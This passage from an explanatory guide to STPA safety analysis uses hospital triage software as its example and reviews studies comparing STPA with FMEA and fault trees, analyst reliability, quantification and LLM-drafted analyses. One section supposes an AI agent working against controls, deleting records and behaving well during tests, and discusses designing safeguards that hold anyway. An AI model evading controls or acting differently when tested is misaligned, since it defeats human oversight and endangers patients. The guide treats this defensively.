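| Traceability | Follows a few losses down to requirements, and a few requirements back up to losses | A requirement with no scenario behind it, or a link that makes no sense |
| Control actions | Counts the actions in the drawing and looks for an entry under each of the four types | Blank cells, or "not applicable" without a reason |
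| Controllers | Compares the drawing with a real shift | No managers, no vendor, or nobody who can stop the software |
| Safeguards | Looks for hazards that the analyst dismissed because something else would catch them | "The nurse would notice" |
| Assumptions | Checks that the analyst listed what must stay true, and who monitors it | No list, or no owners |
| Requirements | Describes a test that the system could fail | "Adequate", "appropriate", "vigilant" |

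A reviewer can quickly check whether the table is complete by counting its entries. If the drawing has 12 control actions, the table should have 48 entries, four for each action, although some may be marked "not applicable" with a reason. But a full table covers only what is in the drawing. If the analyst left out the vendor, all 48 entries could be sound even though nobody had considered a bad software update. The reviewer should therefore check the drawing before the tables, preferably with a nurse and a receptionist.

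Analysts can find harms that no requirement prevents by tracing down from a loss. If they also trace up from a requirement, they can find a rule whose purpose nobody remembers, which a manager might later drop to save money.

### A flawed extract

This invented extract comes from a poor analysis of the emergency department.

| Entry | Text | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard H-4 | The software gives a patient the wrong rank | Describes what one component does rather than a state of the department, and links to no loss |
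| Unsafe action 7 | The nurse fails to override because she trusts the software too much [H-4] | Includes a cause, and leaves out the context in which an override is necessary |
| Unsafe action 8 | The senior clinician does not suspend the ranking: not applicable, because nurses will catch any errors | Relies on another safeguard |
| Scenario 7.1 | Human error | Explains nothing that a designer could change |
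| Requirement 12 | Nurses must have adequate training and stay vigilant | Has no possible test, and leaves the screen and the staffing as they are |
| Requirement 13 | The software must comply with all relevant safety standards | Names no standard and links to no scenario |
| Assumptions | None | Unsafe action 8 assumes that nurses catch every error |

A better analysis would connect a loss to a test:

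- **Loss:** a patient dies or suffers avoidable injury (L-1).
- **Hazard:** an urgent patient ranks below less urgent patients (H-1).
- **Unsafe action:** the nurse does not give an urgent rank when an urgent patient ranks below less urgent patients.
- **Scenario:** nobody has recorded how the man looks. The nurse's screen shows only his low rank, so she believes the software took his appearance into account.
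- **Requirement:** the screen must show the entries behind each rank and mark any that are missing.
- **Test:** enter 20 patients with different gaps in their records, and check that the screen marks every gap.
- **Assumption:** the nurse has time to read the entries. The senior clinician checks this on one busy shift a month.

### Whether STPA finds more than older methods

A careful systems-theoretic analysis might still be no better than a fault tree or an FMEA. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared the three methods at the University of Stuttgart, with 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each one to a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes, and the TCAS collision warning system). The researchers rotated the pairings so that every method was used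 on every system. For each method, the students had two hours of training and two hours to list software safety requirements.

| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The students found STPA, FMEA and fault trees about equally easy to understand and use. STPA took longest, but they produced about 10% more requirements per minute with it than with FMEA, and about 45% more than with fault trees.

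The researchers call the first row "recall", which normally means the share of correct answers that someone finds. They had no list of correct answers, so they divided the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three. The averages add up to 100%, so the researchers apparently counted a requirement again when a second method also produced it. A method that led students to write more requirements would therefore score higher, even if some of the extra ones were trivial. Each group also handed in one joint list, which left only three results per method. The researchers were not entirely neutral, because the university develops software for STPA.

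Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), who had developed neither method, found much less difference in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. They applied FMEA to a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes automatically, and compared the result with an STPA of the same system that the lead author had already published in *Hazard analysis of collision avoidance system using STPA*. FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA produced 22, with 30 distinct hazards between them. Eleven appeared only in the STPA and eight only in the FMEA. (One diagram in the paper gives nine instead of 11, because two of the STPA hazards each match two from the FMEA.) STPA gave more detailed causes, but the researchers concluded that the two methods deliver similar results.

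Their STPA would not pass the checklist above, though. Its three controllers were all electronic, so it left out the driver, who receives the warning and can brake. Neither method produced a hazard from human error, which the researchers attribute to how little the system involves people. The STPA also rated a missing collision warning as "negligible" because the automatic braking should prevent the crash, but in the Tempe crash the car's automatic braking was off.

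The study is therefore better evidence about how people use STPA in practice than about what it can do when they use it well. But advocates can blame the analyst for any disappointing result, which makes the method hard to test. If experienced researchers leave the driver out of their analysis, a busy hospital team may well leave someone out too.

Other comparisons mostly favour STPA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis, which looks at how each function of a system could go wrong. In *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, Torkildson (2018) reports that STPA, used with its security extension STPA-Sec, can reveal more hazards than an extended form of FMEA but can take more time. Leveson and her colleagues compared STPA with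 the aviation industry's usual process for aircraft wheel brakes and reported hazards that the usual process had missed. That comparison is less independent because Leveson developed STPA.

### Whether analysts agree with one another

One objection to STPA is that its results depend on who does the analysis. Recording the analyst's choices, such as where to draw the system boundary, helps only if somebody checks them. How much checking an analysis needs depends on how much analysts disagree.

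*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) measured how consistently people apply CAST, the accident investigation method based on the same model as STPA. Researchers trained safety practitioners to use CAST, AcciMap and a newer method called AcciNet, then had them analyse the Tempe crash twice, four weeks apart. Thirty people provided complete results, and the researchers compared the results of ten of them with one another. Consistency was only weak to moderate for all three methods, but different analysts agreed significantly more when they used CAST.

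The exercise was easier than a real investigation. Participants received a list of contributory factors and, for CAST, a finished control structure, so they mainly classified what someone else had found. They also classified only 17 factors with CAST, compared with 37 with AcciMap, which may have affected the comparison. Investigators who had to find the factors themselves would probably agree less.

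A similar test of STPA and two other methods for predicting risks also found weak to moderate reliability and accuracy, although STPA identified the most risks. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared four methods against a benchmark analysis, and STPA came closest. But each method had only one analyst, so STPA may have done best because its analyst was the most skilled.

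The hospital could depend less on one person by having several people work separately and then combining their results. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that people using that method did poorly individually, but their pooled results were significantly more valid. Experts also thought that some of the apparent false alarms might be real risks. However, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that combining unreliable analyses accumulates false alarms along with correct findings.

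For the triage example, pooling makes sense because a missed scenario could lead to a death, while a false alarm takes up only some of the team's time in a meeting. Disagreements between two analysts are also useful, because they often show that the drawing or a definition is unclear.

### Estimating what is missing

Nobody can prove that an analysis is complete. The four types of unsafe action and the tables of contexts make the search systematic, but only within the controllers and variables that the analyst chose.

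The hospital can roughly estimate how many scenarios it has missed with a method biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose one analyst finds 20 scenarios and another, working separately, finds 15, with 10 in common. The second analyst found half of the first one's scenarios. If her 15 scenarios are also half of the total, there are 30. Together they have found 25, so about five are missing.

This calculation assumes that the analysts work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. Neither is likely to be true. Two analysts with the same training tend to find the same obvious scenarios and miss the same subtle ones, which makes the estimate too low. The hospital should treat the estimate of five as a minimum.

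The reviewer can also collect incident reports the analysts have not seen from other hospitals, and check whether the analysis includes the causes of those incidents. Leveson and Thomas report that in some comparisons the analysts did not know about a past accident, and only STPA revealed its cause. This test is harder than counting hazards, but the evidence again comes from the method's own developers.

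### Ranking a long list

A thorough analysis can also be too long to use. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small system with five components and 20 control actions. It could have up to 80 unsafe control actions and, with four kinds of scenario for each, 320 scenarios. Even analysts who start with broad categories will usually need to decide what to fix first.

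Ranking by severity takes the least work. In the triage example, though, most scenarios could end in a death, so nearly all of them would get the same top rank.

FMEA usually combines three scores. In the version that Sulaman and colleagues used, the analyst scores severity, probability and detection from 1 to 5 and multiplies the scores, which gives a number from 1 to 125. Multiplying can rank a scenario that could kill someone below one that causes a minor delay. Suppose, with invented scores, that the first could kill a patient (5), is rare (2) and is fairly easy to detect (2), which gives 20. The second causes a minor delay (2), is common (4) and is harder to detect (3), which gives 24. The numbers also look more exact than they are, because a severity of 4 is not twice as bad as a severity of 2.

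The paper's detection scale also appears to be reversed. A cause that existing controls will almost certainly detect scores 5, and one they will probably miss scores 1, so multiplying the scores gives priority to the problems that are easiest to catch.

A better alternative for STPA is to rank scenarios by severity and then by whether anyone could correct the problem before harm occurs. The old-screen scenario, in which the nurse's list stops updating, would rank high because she has no sign that anything is wrong. This ranking requires measuring how long detection and correction take.

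The hospital could instead group scenarios by remedy. If ten scenarios involve information missing from the nurse's screen, one change might deal with all of them. This is an efficient way to spend money, but a serious scenario that needs its own remedy could wait a long time.

### Adding probabilities

STPA does not produce probabilities, which frustrates managers who have to compare the cost of a safeguard with its benefit. The usual reply is that a made-up number is worse than none. Carlucci and colleagues considered quantitative modelling for loss of control over AI agents and rejected it because there is no established way to break such an event into measurable steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of what AI systems tend to do are too immature to supply the figures.

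The reply is weaker for scenarios that involve ordinary equipment. Suppose the connection to the nurse's screen drops twice a month for 30 minutes each time. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example. One urgent patient arrives every two hours on average, so about one every two months arrives while the screen is out of date. If the alarm fails 1 time in 20, this happens without a warning about once every 40 months. A manager can use that figure to decide whether a second alarm is worthwhile.

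This combination uses STPA to find the scenarios and a fault tree to calculate how often they would occur. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body funded largely by electricity companies, combines them this way in HAZCADS, its method for digital controls in nuclear plants. The hospital would have to collect failure rates, keep them current, and check that the failures are independent. If one power cut could disable both the connection and the alarm, an estimate of once every 40 months would be too optimistic.

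Human decisions are harder to quantify. Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make particular errors and how conditions such as stress affect those errors. Thron and colleagues, who studied how cyberattacks affect operators, link its results to the unsafe control actions in STPA. The hospital could get a more relevant figure for the triage nurse from simulated shifts, but each one takes staff time.

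Quantifying only some scenarios can also distort decisions. A manager may fund the second alarm because its benefit has a number, and neglect the nurse's misunderstanding of the software because nobody has measured it. A report should therefore list unmeasured scenarios beside the measured ones and never enter them as zero.

### Controllers that work against the system

Another objection is that STPA grew out of engineering, where the people in a control structure are mostly trying to do their jobs and the machines are built to do theirs. An AI agent or a dishonest employee might instead try to get around the controls.

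The third step of STPA handles deliberate harm fairly well, because an action can be unsafe whatever the motive. An agent that deletes patient records causes the same hazard whether it made a mistake or intended to. Identifying causes and testing are harder, because an adversary can create a combination of events that the analyst thought would happen only by coincidence, and can behave well during a test. The prompts from Barrett and colleagues address some of these problems, and STPA-Sec covers deliberate attackers.

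The analyst can also write requirements that do not depend on the controller's cooperation, such as having the database refuse delete commands. If an adversary can reach several safeguards, the analyst should assume that they could all fail together. The risk of joint failure is a bigger problem for quantitative methods, because multiplying failure rates assumes that nobody is causing the failures on purpose.

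### Using language models to draft the analysis

Language models can produce long lists quickly, and some measured results have improved. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which at most about half of the output was correct. In their own study, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes and lists of losses and hazards, and had it write 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged the results.

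| Rating | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and useful | 39 | 49 |
| Correct but useless | 6 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 5 | 0 |

The score of 49 out of 50 for scenarios is too high. The lists in the prompt included hazards from other systems, such as a satellite and a nuclear power plant, and 22 of the 50 scenarios addressed such hazards. One of them was "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which does not help someone designing wheel brakes. The raters marked all 22 as correct and useful. Without them, the score falls to 27 out of 50.

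Some links were wrong too. One unsafe action in the paper is that the brake computer does not engage automatic braking when required. The model linked it to the hazard of aircraft flying too close together instead of the hazard of leaving the runway. Software that only checked whether each action had a link would accept this one, so a reviewer has to read the links. The test also used a published example that the model may have seen in training, and the researchers did not measure what the model missed.

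The model did better at identifying which hazards could lead to which losses. Across five other examples, its answers matched those in Leveson and Thomas's handbook for 66 of 75 hazard-loss pairs. In the other nine, it added a link that the handbook did not have. At least one of these additions was clearly right, the link between exposing a bystander to radiation and injuring a bystander.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe errors that language models make when they draft an STPA, such as citing standards that do not apply or do not exist and writing constraints too vague to test. Their tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why the combination doesn't apply. The tool then runs eight automatic checks for problems such as vague wording,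 unverified standards and missing links. It will not produce a PDF or email the report until someone fixes the errors or gives a written reason for overriding the block.

These checks would catch several faults in the flawed extract, including "adequate training". But the language model also draws the control structure, so if it omits the vendor, the tool creates no slots for the vendor's actions. The checks also don't test whether a precise requirement is safe. A 90-minute time limit for ranking patients would be specific and testable, but far too long.

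With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. It is hard to tell how much the models agreed, because measured agreement depends heavily on the method used to compare their lists. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement when models used different names for the same controller. Counting shared words worked better, but for most types of entry it still found 43 to 61 percentage points less agreement than a comparison based on meaning.

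The researchers tested their own tool, and one of them, Cody Fleming, developed STECA. However, they openly report that an early result that looked promising disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings.

Drafting with a language model shifts much of the work to checking. If the model writes 320 scenarios, checking them at three minutes each takes a person 16 hours. A tired reviewer may start approving them without much thought, as the triage nurse might with low ranks. The hospital would probably do better to have its own staff define the losses and draw the control structure, use the model to suggest unsafe actions and scenarios, and have an analyst write some before seeing the model's list.

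### What safety standards accept

A reviewer can check an analysis against the 2025 SAE standard, although the standard does not oblige anyone to use STPA.

Car makers have two relevant standards. ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in vehicle electronics, requires companies to identify hazards systematically. A note in it, which Raeisdanaei and colleagues quote, describes FMEA and HAZOP as suitable ways to support this. The note does not mention STPA, although a company could argue that STPA is systematic too. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, which is closer to STPA's purpose. It includes guidance on STPA in an annex, but does not require companies to use the method.

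Aviation companies commonly follow a recommended practice called ARP4754A. *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) compares this practice with the systems-theoretic approach and proposes a way to include STPA in later versions of the practice. Following ARP4754A is one way to show that an aircraft meets the rules, but EU law does not require it. A manufacturer could therefore use STPA as part of its evidence, but would have to persuade the regulator that the evidence was sufficient.

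Carlucci and colleagues report that general-purpose AI has no established risk management standard, and so none that recommends STPA. They describe proposals for a standard as preliminary. They also mention IEC 63187, a technology-neutral standard in development that takes a modern approach to risk, but say it is not expected to deal fully with advanced general-purpose AI.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would cover the triage software once they apply. The Act requires a risk management process but does not specify a hazard analysis method. The software's provider could use STPA as part of that process, but a finished STPA would not by itself show that the software complied with the law.
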